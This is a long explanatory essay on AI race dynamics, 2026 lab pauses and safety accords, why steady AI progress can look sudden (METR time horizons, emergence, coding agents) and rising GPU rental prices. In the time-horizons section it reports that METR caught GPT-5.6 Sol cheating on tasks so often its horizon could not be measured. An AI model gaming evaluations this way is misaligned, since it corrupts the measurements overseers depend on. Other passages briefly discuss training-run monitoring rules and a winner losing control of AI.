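Anthropic does not promise to pause when a careless competitor is close behind, the case that worries people who write about races. It says only that it would strongly consider pausing in situations its commitment does not cover. This fits the 2013 model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which a leader who knows its rivals' capabilities is only as cautious as its lead allows.

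Anthropic reasoned that if it stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose the ability to do useful safety research. It also wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it had loosened its rules based on what it expected competitors to do.

Anthropic (2026) gave two reasons for the new policy besides competition: tests had become too ambiguous to show whether a model was dangerous, and some of the strongest security measures might be impossible without government help. The policy kept the safeguards that were already in use. Anthropic had introduced stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse in May 2025, at what it considered a reasonable cost, and it promised to maintain or improve them. It also promised to publish regular reports on risk.

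The "race to the top" also had some success. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version, and governments in California, New York and the European Union later began requiring developers to publish such frameworks. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI judged it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that nobody would follow, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The policies are stronger evidence that competition weakens promises about future models than that it has weakened protection on current ones.

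### Whether a race had to happen

Scott Alexander argued in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* (2023) that countries do not usually race for new technologies in any sense that matters. Thomas Edison got rich from electricity, Henry Ford from cars and Bill Gates from computers, but every developed country ended up with all three, and the balance of power hardly moved. He considers nuclear weapons an exception because a country either has them or doesn't, whereas a country without stealth bombers just has slightly worse planes. He thinks AI is like stealth bombers unless it suddenly starts to improve itself without limit. In that case he expects whoever "wins" to lose control of the AI, so safety would matter more than speed.

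His argument works well against people who call AI an ordinary technology but insist that their country must get it first. It works less well against the claim that developers are racing, which requires only that they hurry. Ford and his competitors hurried, though none of them came to dominate the world. A temporary lead can also matter. The American army had far more trucks than the German army in the Second World War, though America's larger industry and better oil supply probably explain that better than any race to invent the car.

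A second argument is that people create the race by talking about it. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, apply a version of this argument to governments. They grant the usual premise for racing, that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. They argue that such an advantage would also give rivals a reason to attack before the project was finished, make losing control of the AI disastrous for the country that built it, and give whoever controlled the AI dangerous power at home. Informed governments should therefore prefer that nobody race, and would race only if they expected others to. They call this a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is better whatever the rival does.

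Invented payoffs for one government show why the distinction matters:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race, in a trust dilemma | 3 | 2 |
| Race, in a prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 |

Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 4p on average. In the trust dilemma, racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so the government should hold back if p is above two-thirds. If an adviser lowers the government's estimate of p from 80% to 50%, racing becomes the better choice, even if the adviser is wrong about the rival. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth 2 + 3p, which is more than 4p at any probability, so what advisers say about the rival doesn't change which choice is better.

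Katzke and Futerman believe that governments could check whether others were holding back, because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. Shulman and Armstrong had been more pessimistic because they assumed that AI research needed little besides skilled people and computers. Developers now use enormous data centres, which make a project harder to hide. A company, however, bears only part of the harm from a disaster, so its payoffs may be closer to the prisoner's dilemma even if those of governments are not.

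Forecasters of the race helped to start it. According to a comment on *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman)*, Musk and Altman had both read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and each met him at least once in 2015. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, by getting people interested in it, helping DeepMind to find funding, and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky was one of Altman's fiercest critics, which may have affected what Altman wrote, but Altman was in a position to know what influenced the decision to start OpenAI.

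Researchers who worried about safety also helped advance AI. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate* accuses them of speeding up the race, pointing out that Amodei co-led the OpenAI team behind GPT-2 and GPT-3. It also says Paul Christiano, who had warned that a gradual takeoff would leave only a few years to act, helped make that work possible.

The counterargument is that commercial incentives alone would have been enough to drive the competition. Early in 2016 Brockman listed what other companies were paying or offering researchers, including about $800,000 a year for one person at Facebook and a verbal offer of about $1.25 million for another. Those companies wanted AI for their existing businesses. Google declared its "code red" because ChatGPT threatened its search engine, and it would have had the same reason to do so if nobody had written about superintelligence.

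Google had much the same technology and the same shareholders before ChatGPT, but it waited to release a chatbot. OpenAI, which forced it to hurry, existed partly because its founders had read forecasts about AI. Somebody would probably have released a popular chatbot eventually, and the competition that followed would have looked similar. The forecasters more plausibly affected when the race began and who took part than whether it happened. Their prediction of the race is therefore weaker evidence of foresight than it would be if they had only observed it.

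### What newer race models change

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a developer chose only how much speed to give up for safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) treats speed and safety effort separately. In its baseline, three racing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. If a common rule set the pace that was best for the three together, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%. If a rule instead made them all spend a quarter of their computing power on safety, five times the assumed amount, but did not limit their pace, the chance would fall only to about 54%.

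Gan explains why developers hurry by asking what one of them would gain by waiting. At the racing pace, an extra month's delay reduces the cumulative hazard, the risk added up over time, by 0.083. Suppose a developer values the future 0.25% less for each month of waiting and bears a third of the danger that its own speed adds. Without a prize for being first, it would accept a month's delay for any reduction above 0.0075. Impatience and shared danger therefore explain little of the hurry, and Gan attributes the rest to competition for commercial leadership.

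That conclusion depends heavily on his assumptions. He took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose a level of competition that would lead developers to put half their computing power into research. His calculation shows how strong competition would have to be to produce such a race, but doesn't measure how strong it is.

Some newer results reverse the earlier advice about secrecy. In the 2013 model, developers who knew nothing about each other's capabilities took the least risk. Gan describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026) in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. In his own model, if every developer published its findings immediately, all of them would slow to the coordinated pace, because nobody could get ahead. The results differ because the models cover different kinds of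 openness. Learning that a rival is close behind makes the leader nervous, whereas sharing the technology removes the lead. Gan does not expect the full effect in practice, because real developers publish late and keep some findings to themselves, and foreign competitors can use whatever they publish.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) finds that when one developer slows down alone, the others slow down by less, so a single company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. But delaying may be less of a sacrifice than the length of the delay suggests. The paper assumes that computing power quadruples every year. A developer that waited a year could then follow its original research schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put much of the rest into safety. Whether that would provide enough protection depends on how productive safety research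 is, which nobody has measured.

### The 2026 pauses and the White House accord

In August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be critically dangerous for cybersecurity. OpenAI also put its largest training run on hold. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, many other jobs stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to safer systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that a new monitoring system added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

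Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes new rules for stopping a training run. Monitoring tools should raise an alert within half an hour of detecting something worrying. If staff can't rule out a false alarm within another half hour, they must pause the run.

In a later post, OpenAI described pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and said that this set it back competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

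These pauses show that a developer can sometimes stop during a race. OpenAI paused in August even though Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. But the August pause lasted only two weeks and followed a security breach, which a company has selfish reasons to fix. The pauses do not show whether OpenAI would stop for several months over a danger that had not yet caused an incident, with a competitor about to overtake it. OpenAI seems to doubt that developers can do this alone. It has since proposed that they all agree to prove their safeguards adequate before passing certain levels of capability, arguing that a developer that holds back by itself may fall behind. It did not specify the exact levels.

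On 29 September 2026, OpenAI and five of its competitors (Anthropic, Google, xAI, Nvidia and Meta) all put their names to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, it commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on how fast they develop AI. In his model, the accord could lower the risk by making developers put more effort into safety, but it would not slow them down, because each would gain as much as before from going faster.

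The accord does show that fierce competitors will accept the same safety duties when none of them has to slow down. The accord's main cost to them is the controls and audits, and this is probably small compared with what they spend on data centres.

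## 2020 to 2026: why steady progress can look sudden

ChatGPT, which alarmed Google in 2022, used much the same technology as Google's own chatbot, yet to most people AI seemed to have changed overnight. Steady progress can look sudden for three reasons. An AI may be of little use for a task until it is reliable enough. Tests may give no credit for partial success. And people tend to underestimate exponential growth, even when they can see the figures.

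### A task with twenty steps

Suppose organising a business trip takes 20 steps, and a mistake in any of them ruins the trip. If an AI gets each step right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it completes the task with probability p²⁰. Suppose also that a completed trip is worth $100 to the customer, and a ruined one costs $50 to discover and fix.

| Success on each step | Success on all 20 steps | Average gain per attempt |
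|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | −$32 |
| 95% | 36% | +$4 |
| 98% | 67% | +$50 |
| 99% | 82% | +$73 |

Success on each step rises by only a tenth from the top row to the bottom, but success on the whole task rises almost sevenfold. The customer's best choice changes even more abruptly, from never using the AI to using it every time, once success per step passes about 94.7%, because below that level the AI loses money. This level is a usefulness threshold, a level of reliability below which a system has little practical value for a task.

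By the same arithmetic, an AI that gets each step right 90% of the time has an even chance of completing a task of about 7 steps. At 95% the length rises to about 14 steps, at 98% to about 34 and at 99% to about 69. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task the AI can manage.

Real mistakes are not independent, and a good worker notices and fixes some of them. If an AI that gets 95% of steps right could catch and fix half its mistakes, it would complete 60% of the trips instead of 36%. Learning to check its work would then help almost as much as cutting its error rate from 5% to 2%.

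In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander illustrates a threshold by imagining an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, while people can measure it only vaguely. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, a third-tier journal publishes a paper reporting that the AI seems to be getting better at some benchmark. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, the AI transforms society. The growth rate is the same in both years, but people discover this only later, after working out what to measure.

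Alexander used this example to explain Yudkowsky's view that a precursor can have most of the technology and little of the impact. It also describes a world in which progress is gradual and still surprises people. But the example assumes a smooth curve, and nobody knows how to measure an effective IQ of 5. Someone free to choose the scale afterwards can usually find one that makes past progress look smooth.

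### Tests that give no credit for near misses

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues, most of them at Google, called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones did not. For several families of language models, they plotted training compute against scores on tests such as arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. On many of these tests, scores stayed close to chance as compute grew tenfold or a hundredfold, and then rose sharply. OpenAI's GPT-3 models could hardly add three-digit numbers until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³.

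These results were hard to reconcile with gradual progress. If abilities really arrived like this, a developer could train a somewhat larger model and get abilities it had no reason to expect from its earlier results.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring had created most of the apparent jumps in ability. More than 92% of the emergent abilities they found in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two scoring rules. One gives a mark only if the answer matches the correct text exactly, and the other only if the model ranks the correct option highest.

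They then scored GPT-3 models on multiplication and addition by counting how many symbols in an answer would have to change to make it right. The sharp rise became a steady improvement. When they asked many more questions, they also found that the smaller models were better than chance. A model that answers 0.5% of questions correctly will most likely score zero on a test of 100. Finally, they produced apparent emergence in image-recognition models, where nobody had reported it, by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

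Suppose an answer has five digits and the model must get all of them right. A model that gets each digit right 50% of the time will score 3%, while models with 80% and 95% accuracy per digit will score 33% and 77%. This is the same arithmetic as in the 20-step task, so the criticism does not rule out thresholds. A bank, for example, can't use a balance with one wrong digit. Giving credit for each correct digit is better for predicting how the next model will perform, but requiring the whole answer to be right is often better for judging whether anyone will pay for that model.

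Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the criticism, writing that exact matching could disguise steady improvement as emergence, but they doubted that this explained every case. Later work partly supports both sides. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by their size. On some tests, models scored no better than chance until their predictions reached a certain quality, even under a smoother score. Schaeffer and colleagues found in 2024 that multiple-choice results are hard to forecast even when the underlying improvement is smooth, because a score also depends on how much probability the model gives each wrong answer. Many of the jumps therefore came from the scoring, but a developer in 2022 could not have relied on a smooth curve to predict which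 ability would come next.

Underlying measures can also change abruptly while capability scores do not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), OpenAI's data on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, recently broke from its trend, while two composite measures of capability stayed on theirs. Whether 2026 looks smooth can therefore depend on the choice of measure. In December 2026, researchers hypothesized that the discrepancy may arise because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

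### Underestimating exponential growth

William Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria reported the best-known experiments on this in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975). They showed people a few years of data on a rapidly growing quantity, such as a pollution index, as numbers or a graph, and asked them to estimate a later value. It was not unusual for two-thirds of the participants to give answers below 10% of the correct value. Faster growth made the errors larger. Explaining exponential growth beforehand did not help, and neither did everyday experience of growing quantities.

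People made the same error about the pandemic. In three studies of Americans in March 2020, the psychologists Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast found that participants tended to think of the rise in Covid cases as a straight line. Warning them about this mistake raised both their estimates of how fast the virus was spreading and their support for social distancing.

Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele (2020) told participants about a country with 974 cases of a disease, growing by 26% a day. It would have about a million cases in 30 days, or about 13,000 if restrictions cut the growth to 9% a day. Most participants drastically underestimated how many cases the restrictions would avoid. They did better when the experimenters described growth by its doubling time. The typical participant was right when asked how much time the restrictions would gain.

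These studies do not prove that exponential growth bias explains surprise at AI. Participants had figures to extrapolate from, while most people in 2022 had never seen a chart of AI progress. The bias probably matters more for investors, officials and journalists who follow the figures. It may also be smaller for AI than for pollution, because researchers usually report AI progress as a doubling time.

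### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the steadiest measure available. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and either pays skilled professionals to do them against the clock or estimates how long they would take. A model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

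chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is how steeply its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, that chance is one half. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long the task takes a person, not how long the AI works. The AI usually finishes several times faster.

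In the 2025 paper, horizons at 80% success were about five times shorter than at 50%. At that ratio, a model with a 50% horizon of five hours has an 80% horizon of one hour. If the curve held that far, its 99% horizon would be about a minute and a half. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks. But the calculation suggests how a model that can sometimes do half a day's work could still be useless to someone who needs it to be right every time.

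METR (2026) revised the measurements in January, using 228 tasks instead of 170. The horizon doubled every 196 days over the whole period from 2019, every 131 days from 2023, and every 89 days from 2024. The table gives METR's figures for some leading models, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
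| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The horizon grew by 4.3 hours in the nine months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5. A straight-line forecast would have added another 4.3 hours over the next nine months, giving less than ten hours for August 2026, but Opus 4.6 had already passed that in February. Forecasts based on doublings can also be too low. Ajeya Cotra, who had joined METR by then, forecast in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours. In March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this already seemed much too conservative. Her difficulty was choosing the doubling time. Starting from five hours, a year of growth gives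 about 18 hours if the horizon doubles every 196 days, 34 hours if it doubles every 131 days and 86 hours if it doubles every 89 days.

Opus 4.6 was ahead of the trend, but by much less than AlphaGo was. At the post-2023 rate, the time horizon takes a little over five months to grow from 5 hours to 12, and Anthropic did it in two and a half. Even that lead depends on a handful of tasks. METR (2026) found that without the tasks it had published, the horizon fell to just over 7 hours, which would put the model almost exactly on trend.

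The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had thought a much larger leap was plausible, to a horizon of eight hours by August 2025, because developers were greatly expanding both reinforcement learning and the size of their training runs. As he wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), progress was somewhat faster than before but included no very large jumps.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models could complete was doubling every 3.6 months. It describes METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks.

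### How far to trust the time horizons

The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would change each horizon by a factor of 2.3. As of January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks.

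The longest horizons are the least certain, since few tasks are hard enough to defeat the newest models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in the spring of 2026, but only five of the 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder. METR (2026) caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same way. The model's horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. METR considered neither figure robust.

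Equal steps on METR's scale can differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AIs and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A steadily improving AI would seem to speed up as it crossed the 2-to-30-minute range. GPT-4 was near the bottom of that range and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was beyond the top, so some of the rapid growth between them comes from the scale.

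The largest doubt is whether the horizons apply to ordinary work, because METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can check the answers. In the latest update, METR also asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The best result had still improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from inside OpenAI and Google on the tasks their own employees give to AI. He calculated that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer than those in the companies' data. The comparison mixes different tasks and ways of scoring, but the gap is large enough to suggest that employers cannot predict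 when AI will become useful from a smooth rise on METR's tasks alone.

One related measure, the length of task that models can do without first writing out their reasoning, did jump. *Think Fast*, an earlier study using data up to April 2026, gave a median forecast that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and estimated that it would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes already. The estimate is rough because the tests were almost too easy for Astra, but a horizon of around 30 minutes would be about three years ahead of the forecast. By the standard for the claim that progress was gradual, this is a serious exception, though it concerns a narrower ability than completing a task by any means.

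### ChatGPT: a jump in use

When ChatGPT appeared, its test scores were in line with those of earlier models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored 44% in 2020, DeepMind's Gopher 60% at the end of 2021, and Google's PaLM 69% in April 2022. GPT-3.5, the family of models behind ChatGPT, scored 70%. GPT-4 reached 86% in March 2023. Members of the ChatGPT team later told *MIT Technology Review* that the public's reaction had surprised them, because much of the technology had been available for months.

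Helpfulness had improved more abruptly, but earlier. In January 2022 OpenAI released InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 with extra training on people's judgements of its answers. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. This is good evidence for Yudkowsky's point that one modest addition can greatly increase a system's value. Hardly anyone outside the industry noticed, because OpenAI's customers were mainly software developers.

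The number of users jumped when ChatGPT was released in November 2022. The obstacle it removed was mostly lack of access, since it was free and anyone who could type a question could use it. It had a million users within five days, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January. The general public was surprised, but largely by progress that had already happened.

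### Coding agents: a jump in usefulness

A coding agent is an AI that writes, runs and corrects software on its own. In February 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, wrote that these agents basically didn't work before December 2025 and basically had worked since, and that the change had not been gradual. Karpathy had helped to build this technology and used it every day, so even people who follow every new model closely can experience a jump.

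METR's measurements for those months look ordinary. METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025, a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and considered it an incremental, on-trend improvement. Opus 4.5 came out a few days later, and its gain over GPT-5, released in August, was slightly smaller than the trend would predict. However, the confidence intervals are too wide to rule out a jump of several months' progress.

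The results for individual tasks are less smooth. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A new model can therefore turn constant failure into constant success. METR listed the six published tasks that Opus 4.5 did not always complete, and compared its results with those of Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later:

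| Task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Training a small chatbot by reinforcement learning | 0% | 100% |
| Finding the formula behind some data | 0% | 83% |
| Writing a program to solve coding problems with AI | 25% | 100% |
| A small study of how results improve with scale | 25% | 86% |
| Repairing a faulty part of a model | 50% | 100% |
| A local research question | 0% | 0% |

An engineer whose work resembled the first task would have seen the AI go from useless to dependable in one release, while someone whose work resembled the last task would have seen no change. METR's average is smooth partly because it combines many such jumps that happened at different times.

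Spending on coding agents also rose unevenly. Anthropic reported that annualised revenue from its agent, Claude Code, had passed $500 million by September 2025 and reached $1 billion in November. It then more than doubled in the first six weeks of 2026, to over $2.5 billion. This uneven growth fits Karpathy's account better than METR's curve does. But revenue also depends on marketing, prices and word of mouth, and not every buyer had crossed the same threshold. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

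Some apparent jumps come from the timing of releases. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that progress could look like a sudden step at Mythos Preview if only public models are counted. When he includes the models Anthropic used internally, he sees a steeper slope instead of a single step, and he attributes the steeper slope partly to AI speeding up research.

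### When everyone crosses a threshold at once

Steady progress in capability can have sudden effects. If a million companies find AI useless one year and indispensable the next, their behaviour, hiring and profits would all change suddenly, and it seems wrong to call that an illusion. People who report a jump in their own work are usually right about it. They are mistaken only if they conclude that the technology itself must have jumped, or that nobody could have seen the change coming.

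How sudden the total effect is depends on how similar the thresholds are. Take the 20-step task again, and suppose that many companies do it:

| Success on each step | Companies using AI if all require 60% success | Companies using AI if requirements are spread evenly from 40% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 95% | 0% | 0% |
| 98% | 100% | 54% |
| 99% | 100% | 84% |

Real requirements vary much more, because tasks differ in length and in how much harm a mistake does. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. Even a hundredfold range takes about two years and five months to cross if horizons double every 131 days. A simultaneous crossing is therefore unlikely for the whole economy. It is much more plausible within one occupation, particularly as a developer can release the same model to every programmer in the world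 on the same day, whereas a factory owner who wanted a steam engine had to wait for somebody to build one.

Variety offers less protection against dangerous uses. If an AI becomes good enough to carry out a serious cyberattack, one attacker can do serious harm with it, even if most people have no use for it yet. Crossing a threshold in AI research, unlike one in accounting, could also help a developer reach the next threshold sooner.

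The smooth curve is still useful in these cases, at least to developers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) relies on approximate continuity because it lets Google DeepMind test its safety methods on each system and find mistaken assumptions before building the next. Developers could still do this despite a large jump in effects if they were measuring the right abilities beforehand. Governments and the public would have a much harder time because they mostly see the effects.

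It could also delay any warning from hardware prices, because rents could stay low through years of steady progress and rise only when many buyers cross a threshold together. The warning would come earlier if enough buyers with modest requirements crossed first to use up the spare chips.

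## 2023 to 2026: the price of AI hardware falls and then rises

Rents on AI chips were high in the first year or so after ChatGPT, then fell through 2024 and most of 2025, staying low during a long stretch of steady AI progress. They began rising again around the start of 2026, when coding agents had become useful to many companies at once. By then AI developers were large enough customers of the chip industry that their demand could move its prices.

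### What Shulman predicted

Christiano had imagined buyers bidding up the price of hardware at a late stage of AI progress, and Carl Shulman later explained in more detail when that would happen. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, from June 2023, Patel asked him whether chip factories could supply $100 billion of GPUs for a single training run. Shulman was sure they could. In 2021 Nvidia accounted for less than a tenth of sales at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes its chips, and most of those chips were not for AI. Manufacturers could therefore make more than ten times as many AI chips just by switching existing factories to them.

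A trillion-dollar training run would need new factories. Shulman said that if AI was earning a great deal by then and factories were the bottleneck, "their price could skyrocket". He thought a future version of the H100 might earn close to $10 million a year, which would let buyers pay ten times as much to get factories built faster. The same reasoning applies to the price of chips.

His forecast was conditional and had no date, and he also gave reasons to expect cheaper chips. Nvidia's profit margin was huge and might shrink as production grew. If engineers ran out of ways to improve chips, manufacturers could make the same design for years, and the cost of buying computing might fall by another factor of ten.

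In the 2024 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Shulman attributed the H100's price of about $30,000 partly to "enormous markups" after a sudden rise in demand. He argued that expanding production very quickly would push prices up further. TSMC had revenue of about $70 billion in 2022, and its factories and equipment were worth about $100 billion. To recover that $100 billion in one year instead of many, it would need to charge more than twice as much. Shulman thought buyers could afford this, since a chip that did the work of someone paid $100 an hour would earn $30,000 in 300 hours.

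Shulman also thought TSMC was underestimating demand. In 2023 the company said that AI chips made up 6% of its revenue and that their share would reach the teens within five years. He was probably right, since Patel says AI now takes 60% of the output of N3, one of TSMC's most advanced manufacturing processes, and will take 86% by the end of 2027.

Another of Shulman's forecasts has a consequence for prices that he did not spell out. 80,000 Hours quotes him as saying that doubling the amount of computing had historically produced about a fifth of a doubling in the computer industry's revenue. He expected this to rise to a full doubling or beyond as AI became able to replace people in more kinds of work. Revenue is price times quantity, so if each doubling of computing produces a doublings of revenue, the price of a unit of computing is multiplied each time by

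2^(a − 1)

When a is 0.2, the price falls by 43% with every doubling. When a reaches 1, the price stops falling, and if a were 1.5, the price would rise by 41% with every doubling. Anyone who accepted Shulman's forecast in 2024 should therefore have expected computing to stop getting cheaper eventually, and perhaps to become more expensive.

These statements amount to a forecast of a scramble for chips and explain well why it could raise prices, but they don't predict that a chip released in 2022 would cost more to rent in 2026 than in 2025. Most market observers expected it to cost less. 정 (2026) recalls in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* that in 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused large technology companies of inflating their profits by overestimating how long their AI chips would last. His accusation makes sense only if old chips lose their value quickly.

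### From $8 to $2 and back up

According to the consulting firm BCG, renting an H100 cost about $8 an hour at the peak in early 2024, $1.96 in late 2025 and $2.64 in April 2026. The shortage behind that peak had begun by June 2023, when Shulman mentioned that many companies were waiting for H100s so they could start larger training runs. Rents fell after the peak as Nvidia delivered far more H100s.

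Most of the fall probably came during 2024. BCG also cites an index by the data company Silicon Data, in which the H100's rent never fell more than 11% below its January 2025 level. If the lowest rent was $1.96, the rent in January 2025 was about $2.20. Patel dates the low to February 2026 instead, and wrote in July that spot prices had risen by more than 40% since then.

Cloud companies raised their list prices too. 潘 reports in *AI算力成本节节攀升，GPU价格"像石油一样"随供需起伏* that Nebius, which rents out GPUs, raised its on-demand computing prices by about 30% from 1 June, and that Amazon raised its prices for reserved GPU blocks by about 20% from 1 July. Before 2022, Amazon had left its GPU prices unchanged for years.

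On 7 September the H100 rented for $3.28 on the trading platform Ornn, up from $2.69 a month earlier, according to 정. Ornn said the chip should have been losing value on an ordinary depreciation schedule. Companies that could not get enough of Nvidia's newer chips were apparently renting older ones instead.

Nebius then raised its prices again, by about 20% from 1 October. The figures in *GPU云服务掀涨价潮* (赵) come from screenshots that circulated online, which Nebius had not publicly confirmed. The table lists them with Ornn's prices and the "implied" rents for late November from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

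| Rent per GPU-hour in 2026 | H100 | H200 | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ornn, 7 September | $3.28 | $4.56 | $6.75 | n/a |
| Nebius list price before October | $3.85 | $4.50 | $7.15 | $7.85 |
| Nebius list price from 1 October | $4.50 | $5.40 | $8.50 | $9.50 |
| Implied price, 28 November | $2.95 | $6.88 | $9.52 | $10.85 |

If the top and bottom rows are comparable, the B200 became 41% more expensive in under three months while the H100 became 10% cheaper. The change in the H200's price is harder to explain, because it has the same processor as the H100 with more memory, yet its premium over the H100 rose from 39% to 133%. A memory shortage might explain some of that rise, but the H200's rental price also jumped by 14.7% in a single week, which suggests that a few deals can change the figure substantially.

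### Why the indices disagree

In mid-October, two measures of the hourly rent for an H100 differed by 79 cents. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), the lower figure, $2.74, came from completed rentals at specialist GPU companies and gave more weight to large deals. The higher figure, $3.53, was the median of 36 on-demand prices advertised by 34 providers, calculated before the week's data were complete.

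Both can be accurate. Suppose ten companies rent out 1,000 H100s in total, all advertised at $3.50 an hour, and one big customer negotiates a rate of $2.60 for 900 of them. The median advertised price is $3.50, but the average GPU rents for $2.69. Large buyers rarely pay the advertised rate, and BCG adds that each index adjusts differently for differences between providers, so the same chip can have quite different prices on the same day.

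The disagreement matters most when someone combines figures from different indices into one series. The completed-rental index rose 4.6% in the 30 days before 16 October, so it stood at about $2.62 in mid-September. Ornn's price was $3.28 nine days earlier. The two were probably measuring different things, since otherwise the market would have fallen by a fifth in nine days. Comparing BCG's $1.96 with Ornn's $3.28 would give a rise of 67%, but an unknown part of that rise comes from changing the index.

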